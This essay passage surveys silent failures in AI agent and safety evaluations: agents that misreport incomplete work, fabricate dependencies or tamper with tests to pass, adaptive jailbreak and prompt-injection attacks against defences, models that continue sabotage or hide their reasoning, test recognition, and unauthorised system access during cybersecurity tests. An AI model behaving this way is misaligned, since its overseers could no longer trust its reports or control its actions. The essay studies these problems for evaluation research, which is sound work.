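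A better repair would pair each impossible request with a possible one. The same customer could ask for the same change in the same words, once for a non-refundable ticket and once for a ticket that the rules allow the agent to change. The agent would get credit only if it changed the second ticket and left the first alone. An agent that did nothing, always refused or changed every ticket would score zero. An agent that flipped a coin for each ticket would still pass a quarter of the pairs, so the benchmark would also need a random baseline.

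## Do agents notice when an empty result is a failure?

When an agent searches a real database and gets nothing back, it has to work out whether nothing matched or the search failed. The database's response often looks the same in both cases.

Many agents search through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. *SilentProbe* tested commercial APIs, including one that finds people by their job and employer. Four searches gave these results:

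| Seniority filter | Employees filter | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | none | 160,884 |

This API uses `vp` for vice presidents and `51,200` for companies with 51 to 200 employees. All four responses had the status code for success, and none contained an error. The second search used a synonym that the API doesn't recognise, so it looks as if no company of that size has a vice president. The third used a hyphen where the API requires a comma, so the API ignored the size filter and returned vice presidents at companies of every size. Its count is therefore the same as with no size filter.

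An empty result might make an agent suspicious, but a count of 160,884 looks normal even though it is more than five times too high.

### Comparing three searches

The researchers turned this comparison into a test. For each filter, they searched once with no filter, once with a valid value and once with an altered value, such as a synonym or a different separator. They compared the number of records and the identities of the first five:

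| Result of the altered search | What it means |
|---|---|
| An error | The API reported the problem |
| Same as with the valid value | The API understood the altered value |
| Same as with no filter | The API discarded the filter |
| Empty, though the valid value finds records | The API silently failed to match the value |
| Anything else | The API took the value to mean something different |

The search with the valid value is a positive control. If it returns the same records as a search with no filter, the test can't show whether the API discards altered values. The researchers excluded 42 of 135 filters for this reason. Some of those APIs may ignore the filter regardless of its value, so the study may undercount silent failures.

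They scored 219 altered values from 27 vendors. Some vendors list a filter's accepted values or format in a *schema*, a description that software can check a request against, while others explain them only in prose. Among the altered values that the APIs did not understand, 44 of 61 failed silently when the filter had only a prose description, compared with 0 of 111 when its rules were in a schema.

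In 110 of those 111 cases the request never reached the vendor. The researchers sent every request through Monid, a company that gives customers access to many vendors' APIs, and Monid's software rejected the requests that broke a schema. It can't enforce a rule written only in English. The result therefore shows the value of an enforced schema, but is little evidence of how the vendors would have handled those 110 requests. All four researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid, and they released a record of every call so that others can check individual results.

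Researchers at Virginia Tech and the biotechnology company Genentech found similar failures in public research APIs (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026, *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*). They sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 APIs, and 11 failed silently at least once. Ten of them ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large.

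### What agents tell the user

*SilentProbe* also gave twelve language models search tasks in ordinary English. One filter selected people by department, and its description gave a single example, "executive". The API accepts `hr` and `it`, but returns nothing for `human_resources` or `engineering`. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a value that failed silently. After the researchers listed the accepted values in the schema, they did so in none of 89 attempts. Even without that list, the models failed in only 9 of 178 attempts on two other filters whose descriptions gave the accepted values in prose.

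Those figures show how often agents caused a silent failure. To see whether agents noticed one, the researchers ran 192 full sessions in which the model saw the API's real response and could search again. Ninety-four of these sessions ended with no records.

In 11 of the 94 cases (12%), the agent tried a different value before answering, which the study counted as detecting the failure. None of the 11 found the right records. One agent looking for security staff tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but the API's term was `it`. Another removed the department filter and got 42.6 million unfiltered records.

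In 41% of the 94 sessions, the agent told the user that nobody matched, and in 28% it did so without hedging. In 12% it made up a number. One model answered that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies" after its search returned nothing. In comparison sessions where the search worked, the models did not claim that nobody matched.

The 12% may underestimate how many agents suspected a problem, since an agent could have doubts without searching again, and most answers contained some hedging. But hedging leaves the user to work out whether the search failed, and the user knows less about the search than the agent does.

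Agents can also get the wrong records by searching for something slightly different from what the task requires. One car-search API described its condition filter as "used or new", but the filter also accepted `cpo` for certified pre-owned cars. When asked to find certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for `used` in all 23 attempts and got plausible results. The three-search test can't detect this because `used` is a valid value. Listing all the accepted values fixed this problem too.

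### Reports of finished work

Agents also have to judge whether their own work succeeded. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, tested nine leading models on 69 programming tasks. Each task had 5 to 15 steps, and agents built each step on their own earlier code. Tests that were mostly hidden from the agents graded every step, and missing a single requirement meant failing it. The researchers then classified a sample of 2,157 final reports. In the steps that failed:

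- 52% of agents reported the step complete and named no gap.
- 26% named specific failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, typically with about an hour left.
- 19% ended without a report.
- 3% gave the time limit as a reason for stopping.

Agents reported completion and named no gap in 73% of the steps that passed and 52% of the steps that failed. Such a report is therefore 0.71 times as likely after a failure as after a success, which makes it weak evidence that the step passed. Overall, 65% of steps failed, compared with 57% of steps with such a report. Some models' reports were more informative than others. For Claude Opus 5.5, the failure rate was 43% overall and 26% among steps with such a report, while for Grok 4.7 it was 86% overall and 82% among those steps.

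Many of these agents may have seen no sign of failure. They typically stopped when the public tests or their own tests passed. In a web page layout task, for example, one agent passed every public test but mishandled floating elements, which 2 public tests and 22 hidden tests covered. An agent that misreads a specification will also tend to write tests with the same misreading, and its code will pass them.

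In other cases the agent saw evidence of the fault and explained it away. One agent noticed that its program returned "not a number" where the documentation required zero. The agent accepted this because the previous version did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. Zeng and colleagues say many failures are of this kind but do not count them.

An agent reviewing documents can check whether it has opened them all without hidden tests. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent misleadingly claimed a complete review, contradicting the record of its own actions, or did not mention the gap. These misleading runs were also more likely to miss planted defects than runs that covered every file. As in the billing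 case, a failure can produce the answer the requester hoped for, here that there are no defects, but this time the agent had the information it needed to detect the failure.

Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared final reports with records of the work. All nine reports that the records didn't support claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. This doesn't prove that agents favour good news, because an agent that honestly overlooks a fault will also report success.

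### Tasks that cannot succeed

Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by setting a task that has no honest solution. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) asked agents to set up software that needed a package they could not obtain. In one case, the package was on a company's internal server that the agents could not reach. The software's tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake package or altered the tests.

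In SetupX, an existing set-up system, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Plus did this in all 16 runs without a rule against it and in 15 of 24 runs with one. Some agents quoted the rule and then broke it. One acknowledged that it should report failure, then decided writing the package was allowed because "it's providing the missing dependency that the project requires".

Matter then built a simpler agent and counted how often the tests passed under different conditions:

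| Condition | Qwen3.5 Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| An explicit rule to stop and explain | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| The rule and the tool, with a report ending the run | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

With the rule alone, Qwen's other 13 runs continued until the 60-step limit. When a report ended the run, Qwen reported failure in 15 of its 16 runs. Matter also included software that could be set up honestly, and agents succeeded at this in every run under every condition, so the countermeasures did not simply make them give up.

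In an earlier comparison, the agents faked the package in all 24 runs, whether they were asked to make the tests pass or only to report whether the tests passed. This suggests they weren't just obeying an instruction to make the tests pass. But in Repo2Run, another existing system, the final countermeasure worked only after Matter also replaced the system's prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing tests.

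These counts measure fabrication, which can occur without a false report. Matter graded the final state of the software, so an agent that wrote a fake package and told the user it was fake would still count as cheating.

### Seeking success or missing the failure

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that models write misleading reports because they have learned *apparent-success-seeking*, a tendency to make their work look successful, possibly at the expense of other goals. Greenblatt suspects this comes from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour gets a high grade. If the grader can't tell finished work from work that only looks finished, both get the same grade, and the second takes less effort.

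In one of Greenblatt's examples, Claude Opus 4.5 had to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. It wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code, and the model presented keeping the old versions as a deliberate "additive approach". In another case, a model ran a script to set up some computers, saw errors showing that the script had failed, and reported that the job was done. When Greenblatt later asked about the computers, the model turned out to know about the failure.

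Greenblatt doesn't think this is intentional sabotage, and suspects a mixture of habits that were rewarded in training. The evidence is mostly one person's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually hard tasks, many of them difficult to check. Greenblatt also acknowledges that some examples may reflect a lack of ability.

People who replied to the essay accepted many of its observations but disagreed about their significance. One argued that current models don't strategically cover up their mistakes and that they generally admit them when asked. Greenblatt agreed that models generally admit mistakes when asked, but was less sure that they don't strategically cover them up. Others noted that people in large organisations also exaggerate their successes.

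Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on comparably difficult tasks. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 named gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, compared with at most 37% for the other models. This could indicate progress, but the older Claude models were not tested in the same way.

The rival explanation is that the environment gave no sign of the failure, as when an API returns zero records for an unrecognised word. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs and found that agents usually noticed their first mistake only after an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they noticed it about one time in seven. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in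 a confident, made-up answer. The agents had typically accepted the bad data as soon as they saw it.

Researchers have to make the failure visible to separate the two explanations. Agents should then report honestly if the environment was the only problem, but some should still claim success if agents seek apparent success.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* gives some support to each explanation. Its agents' honesty about declared errors fits the hidden-failure explanation. But when the tool reported success and replaced the requested value with the word "REDACTED", which the agent could see, 45.3% of answers under the main prompt were dishonest, compared with 3.5% when the response broke off before the value. These results come from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a larger model from the same family classified the answers.

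Dip and colleagues ran a more direct test by warning agents about a wrong result. The agents queried an API for the number of records that met two or three conditions, and the API silently returned wrong counts, for example by ignoring a condition. Software around the agent checked each count with extra searches. For example, the number of records that meet conditions A and B, plus the number that meet A but not B, should equal the number that meet A. If the API ignores B, both searches return the full total for A, so the sum is twice what it should be.

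Averaged over seven openly available models, the results were:

| What the agent got | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The wrong count and no warning | 74.0% |
| Permission to say the count cannot be determined, but no warning | 73.3% |
| A warning that the count had failed a check | 70.1% |
| The warning and the permission | 18.2% |
| No count, because the software withheld it | 1.7% |

Permission alone had almost no effect, so the agents needed evidence of the failure. But the warning alone had little more effect, which a hidden failure can't explain. The agents did notice the warning. In an earlier version of the test, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning. They also mentioned the warning in 40% of their wrong answers, so they weren't concealing much in those cases.

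The share of wrong answers also varied among the seven models, from 0% to 59% with both the warning and the permission. Among newer models, the warning alone cut GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose slightly, from 59.0% to 63.2%.

Both studies fit a simpler habit: models answer whenever they have something that could pass for an answer. A suspect count can pass for an answer, and apparently "REDACTED" can too, but an error message can't. Zero records can also pass for an answer when the question is "how many?" Training that rewards answers over admissions of ignorance could produce this habit without teaching models to hide failures.

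This habit doesn't explain the fake packages or the claims to have read unopened files, because in those cases the agent had no ready-made answer to pass on. They are better evidence for apparent-success-seeking, though an agent could also claim to have read a file because it lost track of which ones it had opened. Rahman and colleagues found that agents faked success most often in open-ended, science-style tasks without automatic checks, where a concealed negative result would also be hard to spot.

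Greenblatt reports that when asked "did you complete the full instructions?", models typically admit at once that they haven't. This suggests that they already had this information when they wrote their reports. But the question may also prompt a fresh check, or hint that something is missing. Greenblatt noticed that asking a model to look for issues sometimes made it assume there was one. Also asking the question after successful runs would show how many of these admissions are just agreement with the hint.

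## When does an AI safety test pass because the test failed?

Developers usually test an AI model's protections against misuse by attacking them. They hope the attack fails, but it can also fail because it has a bug. Researchers met this problem with image classifiers (programs that label pictures) several years before they began testing defences for language models.

An *adversarial example* is a picture with small changes that make a classifier mislabel it. The attacker can change each pixel only within a limit, such as 3% of its range, so that people hardly notice the difference. Most attacks look for these changes using the *gradient*, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attack moves all the pixels a little in the direction that increases the error, recalculates the gradient, and repeats hundreds or thousands of times.

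Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the classifier processes the picture. Most tiny changes disappear in the rounding, so the gradient is zero, and the attack doesn't move and reports that it found no adversarial example. But a larger change, still within the limit, could push some pixels up to the next level and fool the classifier, in which case the defence would have disabled the attack without fixing the weakness.

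Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. The researchers repaired the attacks while keeping to the limits set in each defence's paper. Where a step such as rounding blocked the gradient, they calculated the gradient as if the step were smooth, and where a defence added randomness, they averaged over many random draws. Under the repaired attacks, six of the seven classifiers labelled at most 9% of the pictures correctly, and the seventh labelled 55% correctly.

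One of the other two defences trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and the classifier still labelled 47% of attacked pictures correctly. That figure is easier to trust than a near-perfect one because the classifier was fooled often enough to show that the attack worked.

### Signs of a broken attack

Athalye and colleagues also described five comparisons that can expose useless gradients:

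| Comparison | What should happen if the attack works |
|---|---|
| Many small steps or a single step | Many steps succeed at least as often |
| Full access to the classifier or only to its answers | Full access succeeds at least as often |
| A looser or a tighter limit on changes | The looser limit gives more successes |
| No limit on changes | The attack always succeeds |
| The gradient attack or random changes | Random changes find nothing that the gradient attack missed |

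An attacker who can change an image without limit could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so every classifier must fail. Running such an attack is a positive control, like the `assert false` run for smart contracts.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) put these comparisons into a checklist for anyone who proposes a defence. They added others, such as attacking a similar model without the defence and attacking deliberately broken models. They wrote that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in applying them. They also warned that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy every item on the list.

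Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it became common to treat the five signs as a sufficient test for useless gradients, although the signs do not cover every case.

Other researchers neglected the checklist. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) cites 13 later defences that were again less robust than claimed. Pintor and colleagues think the advice was too hard to apply by hand, so they designed six indicators that a program can calculate. One detects what they call *silent success*. An attack might fool the classifier at step 30 but end at step 50 on a picture that the classifier labels correctly. Many attack programs returned only the last picture, so they recorded a failure. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the four most-used Python libraries for creating adversarial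 examples.

### A copy with a known hole

These checks mostly look for symptoms of a failing attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes a test that makes a copy of the defended classifier that is certain to have adversarial examples, then checks whether the evaluator's attack can find one.

A typical classifier has many layers that turn a picture into a list of features, and a last layer that turns the features into a label. The test keeps the earlier layers, so anything in them that obstructs the attack on the original should also obstruct it on the copy. For each picture, the evaluator then takes three steps:

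1. Generate altered versions of the picture, some well inside the permitted limit and some exactly at the limit.
2. Train a new last layer that gives the first group one label and the second group another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the picture.
3. Run the original attack on this copy, starting from the unaltered picture.

The versions at the limit are adversarial examples by construction, because their changes are permitted and alter the label. The attack's score is the share of pictures for which it finds an adversarial example, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the passing score at 0.95. They also tried random changes on each copy. If these succeed almost as often as the attack, the adversarial examples are too easy to find, and passing is only weak evidence that the attack works.

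Researchers applied the test to 13 published evaluations, and 11 failed. One scored 0.04. Its code had left part of the classifier in the wrong mode, which changed the classifier's behaviour during the attack. After the researchers fixed this and allowed more steps, the score rose to 1.0, and the classifier's accuracy under attack fell from the published 60% to at most 1%.

Another defence included a detector that rejects suspicious pictures, and the original attack ignored it. An attack that ignores the detector can still pass the ordinary test, because the detector may rarely reject the pictures in the copy. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added a reversed test, in which the attack must find an adversarial example that the detector rejects. The original attack failed both tests. A new attack that accounted for the detector cut the defence's accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

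The test flagged the evaluations of 11 of the 13 defences, all 13 of which turned out to be weaker than reported. This suggests that the test's sensitivity is about 85%, based on a small sample, but it doesn't show what share of evaluations in the field are bad.

In one of the two cases it missed, the attack pushed the classifier away from the label it had given, when it should have pushed it away from the true label. If the classifier had already got a picture wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The copy makes no mistakes on unaltered pictures, so the bug had no effect on the copy. In the other case, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the planted hole was probably too easy to find.

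If an attack fails the test, its failure to break a defence is poor evidence that the defence is strong, but it does not prove that the defence is weak. An attack that fails the test can still be useful. For four of the defences, even the improved attacks that broke them scored below the pass mark.

### Twelve defences for language models

Defences for language models are mostly meant to stop two kinds of attack. In a *jailbreak*, the user words a request so that the model produces something its developer has forbidden. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will obey them.

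Many developers tested their defences with a fixed list of attacks that had worked on earlier models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. Adapting an attack means trying a prompt, scoring how well it worked and using the score to improve the next attempt. The researchers automated some of these searches and ran an online contest with more than 500 participants.

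The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two defences for prompt injection, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adapted attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

The fixed lists had a different problem from the faulty image attacks. They could reach the model and run as intended, but they detected very few of the weaknesses that a determined attacker could find. Testing the same lists on an undefended model would not necessarily have revealed this problem, because old attacks may still work well there.

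Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, so 90% is not the success rate to expect from a casual attacker. More effort can raise the success rate a great deal. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks. Prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

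Researchers who try to break defences hope their attacks succeed, and a scoring program that is too generous would count some failed attacks as successes. Nasr and colleagues checked by hand to make sure their attacks were not exploiting weaknesses in the scoring.

### Attacks that never arrived

Tests of agents can also go wrong before the attack reaches the model. These tests run on a *harness*, software that sets up the agent's files and emails, runs the agent and scores what it does. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited one harness used to test for prompt injection. The harness had 43 attack scenarios, each with a *payload* (the text containing the attacker's instructions) and a description of where to put it.

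The harness recognised only four exact descriptions of where to put a payload. If a scenario worded the location differently, the harness left the payload out without a warning. It omitted 39 of the 43 payloads (91%) this way and still counted every scenario as an attack.

The default material in these 39 scenarios included one crude payload, so the harness mostly repeated a single attack. The effect on the score depended on how well each model resisted that attack. If the agent had found only harmless material, all 39 scenarios would have been vacuous passes.

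A second fault made agents look more vulnerable than they were. The harness recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, regardless of what the agent did with it. Suppose a user asks for a list of suppliers, and a hidden instruction asks for the suppliers' bank details. Both require a database query, so an agent that looked up only the names would count as compromised. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs with a rule that also checked what the agent did with the tool, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

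The correction was largest for a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The old harness had measured an attack success rate of 62.8%. In a corrected harness, none of the 43 attacks succeeded, although the model opened the material containing the payload in 41 of them.

The missing payloads would suit someone selling a defence, and the generous scoring would suit someone hoping to announce a vulnerability. Neither fault produced a number that looked wrong, but a third did. When the agent failed because a file was missing, the harness recorded the failure as a defence blocking legitimate work. It therefore reported wrongly blocked work even in runs where there was no defence to block it.

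To fix this, Shaw requires every scenario to be *measurement-valid*, meaning that what it claims to measure can be observed when it runs. The payload must reach the agent, and the user's task must be possible. The attacker's action must be able to meet the condition for a successful attack, and legitimate work must not be able to meet it. The new harness checks the set-up before it starts, so a faulty scenario fails visibly instead of silently. For example, it rejects a payload if its location does not exist or if the user's task never requires the agent to read that location.

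A measurement-valid scenario can still contain a weak attack. Shaw used fixed attacks and warns that Llama's 0% attack success rate does not show that the model is safe. Even if the attacks were representative, 43 failed attacks would be consistent with a true success rate as high as about 7%. The audit also covered only one harness, so it doesn't show how often other harnesses lose their payloads.

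### A zero that survived checking

Narisetty and colleagues also got a suspicious result when they tested Progent with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Progent is a defence that checks each action an agent proposes against a set of rules. On office tasks involving email and calendars, the attack success rate was 0% in every condition, even without Progent.

The researchers recognised that a 0% result could mean a broken test, so they examined a representative run. The user had asked about the day's appointments, and the calendar entry that the agent received contained the injected instructions. The agent ignored them and answered the question. The researchers also asked the agent directly to carry out the attacker's six goals, and it could achieve three.

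The researchers kept the result. These checks support it for the three achievable goals, but the agent would have failed at the other three even if it had obeyed. The zero also couldn't show whether Progent works, because there were no successful attacks for it to prevent. They therefore based their comparison on two other sets of tasks, where Progent reduced the attack success rate from 19.0% to 1.9% for banking and from 58.3% to 10.8% for messaging.

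Their own adapted attack gave a more doubtful result. Averaged over the three sets, it succeeded 2.6% of the time against Progent, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. This is a warning sign, because Carlini and colleagues' checklist includes verifying that adapted attacks do better than any other. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They work for LaunchSafe, a company whose security tools use the same general approach as Progent, so they had reason to hope for a strong defence.

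An attack can also appear to fail because the run ended too soon. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long computer tasks with hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, but many of its runs had stopped at a spending limit. The researchers warn that this figure "should not be read as robustness". An agent that stops early may not have reached the hidden instructions, or may not have had time to act on them.

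The 3.2% may also be too low because of how the runs were scored. That figure came from a language model grader that read a record of each run. Automatic checks for traces of an attack, such as altered passwords or stolen files, gave 11.4% for the same tested model. The two methods do not measure exactly the same thing, but a comparison with human reviewers found that the grader tended to miss successful attacks.

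Nguyen and colleagues tested defences on tasks where agents were especially vulnerable. Without a defence, 58.2% of the injection attacks succeeded. Explicit instructions to ignore injected commands reduced this to 14.3%, and two programs that screen text for harmful content reduced it to about 44%. The high starting rate was a positive control because it showed that the attacks worked when undefended. The reductions apply only to these tasks.

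### Abilities that a test does not bring out

When developers test a model for a dangerous ability, they usually hope it fails. A poor test can make a capable model fail, just as a poor attack can make a weak defence look strong. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools and training that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. They might give the model a command line, let it produce many answers and choose the best, or have several copies criticise each other's work.

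*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which some elicitation techniques improved a model's performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. An evaluator who only asks simple questions could therefore be describing what is in effect a much weaker model.

Under the protocol, evaluators run a pilot study, fix serious failures in the set-up and make sure that the model can use its tools properly. Shaw's audit shows why these checks are necessary. An earlier evaluation had concluded that the open model Gemma 4 12B could not use tools under test conditions, but the test environment lacked files and other material that the tasks required. In the corrected harness, the model completed all ten simple tool tasks.

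Another model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, did fail all ten. It would have had a very low attack success rate because an agent that can't use tools can't misuse them either. Shaw reported its security as unmeasurable instead of calling it secure.

Evaluators can't prove that they have found the best way to elicit a model's abilities. AISI describes the work as part science and part craft, and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. A set-up that brought out the last model's abilities may therefore fail with the next one. AISI also points out that malicious users differ in skill, expertise and computing power. A null result can be useful if evaluators report how much effort they made and which users could be expected to do more.

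### Tests that a model can recognise

Some tests look for bad behaviour instead of a dangerous ability. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which a model works alone as a research agent inside an AI company. AISI tested four Claude models and found no case in which a model started sabotaging the research unprompted. A language model helped grade the runs, and human reviewers concluded that the few it flagged as sabotage were grading errors. Reviewing flagged runs removes false alarms but can't reveal sabotage that the grader missed.

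In a second test, AISI gave each model a record of earlier work in which another model had already begun the sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Opus 4.7 never did. These results are a partial positive control for the first test, because they show that the graders could recognise at least some sabotage. But continuing sabotage is different from starting it, and AISI says the relationship between the two is unclear.

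In the second test, a grader that saw only the finished work might also have missed sabotage. AISI looked at runs in which the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it. In 65% of these runs, Mythos Preview's private reasoning did not match what it presented to the user, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

AISI also asked the models to distinguish its scenarios from records of real use, and all four could do so reliably. This doesn't show that they noticed the difference without being asked, or that they behaved better because of it, but AISI says it can't rule this out. If they did both, the absence of sabotage would show only how they behave during tests, and running more scenarios of the same kind would not reveal how they behave in real use.

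### Flaws planted for auditors

Researchers can test methods for finding hidden flaws, and the people who use them, on a model whose flaw is already known. In an exercise Anthropic reported in March 2025, one team trained a model with the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed the automatic graders used in training would reward, even if users would not want it. Four other teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three that found it had access to the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts and read its answers.

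The exercise suggests that how well an audit detects flaws depends heavily on the auditors' access. But it involved only four teams and one planted flaw, which may not be representative of real flaws.

Known incidents can serve the same purpose as planted flaws. Anthropic searched about 141,000 run records and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It disclosed these cases in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of records from other runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. The company discovered the gap in August while preparing records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

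Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known incidents serves as a positive control, but four out of four is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47% at the 95% confidence level. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may be weak evidence of how well the search finds other kinds of incident.

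### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risk that its models are *misaligned*, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affected their behaviour generally.

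Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

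This raises doubt about whether Anthropic's methods are sensitive enough to detect a problem. METR's reviewers could still agree with the conclusion because the model's limited ability gave them a separate reason to believe it. Unpublished examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text.

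Anthropic acknowledges several of the same weaknesses. It writes in its report that models may have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular situations and be harder to find than expected. It still considers general misalignment very unlikely, based on a combination of its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to be adversarial, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. But these arguments may share a fault, because if models recognised tests, both the evidence from earlier models and the tests of current ones could be weaker.

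The argument from limited ability also weakens as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) considered a different danger, that AI could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for the review. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

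## What is "no vulnerability found" worth when an AI says it?

AI agents now find security flaws in programs that experts have checked for years. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISLE, a company that sells AI-based scanning, has been credited with more than 280 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in 78 projects. *finding zero days with any model* (2026), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, describes an AI system that found unreported vulnerabilities and serious bugs in four widely used projects. All four had been through years of security review, so many earlier clean results must have been wrong.

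When an agent finds a flaw, ordinary software can often confirm it. Dolan-Gavitt, in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, explains how the security company XBOW does this. Before an attack, XBOW puts a long random string somewhere outsiders should not be able to read, such as a private file on the server. The agent can't guess the string, so if it reports the right one, it got in. XBOW planted such strings in thousands of web applications, and searching those applications for flaws led to 174 vulnerability reports.

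If the agent doesn't find the string, no comparable check can confirm that the server is secure. The tester doesn't know whether there is any way to reach the string, so it is not a planted fault.

Requiring stricter proof can also produce more reports of "no vulnerability found" when one exists. As evidence that an agent can read private files, XBOW could accept a single web request that returns the server's password file, or it could demand a script that fetches any file by name. Dolan-Gavitt notes that the first rule lets through more false alarms and the second rejects more real flaws.

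### Running the same scan again

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can find a flaw in one scan and miss it in the next. Three AISLE researchers measured this in *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They ran 50 models ten times each on 50 known vulnerabilities. A single run of the best model would find 26.7 of the 50 on average. They calculated that an 80% chance of finding at least 45 would cost $41 with repeated runs of the best model, but under $1 with a mix of cheap models.

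The researchers deliberately chose vulnerabilities that models find on some runs and miss on others, so the figure of 26.7 is not an estimate of how many flaws a model would find in ordinary code. This choice also left out flaws that no model ever finds, so in a real scan the same target might be impossible to reach.

The results varied more than independent coin flips would, which is called *overdispersion*. Suppose a model should detect flaws of a certain difficulty half the time. If the runs were independent, ten runs would all miss such a flaw about once in 1,024 cases. But some of these flaws may be consistently harder for the model than the average suggests, so its misses cluster on those flaws. With the overdispersion that the study measured, the usual formula (the beta-binomial distribution) gives ten misses about once in 54 cases. After nine misses, the chance that the tenth run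 finds the flaw is only about 22%.

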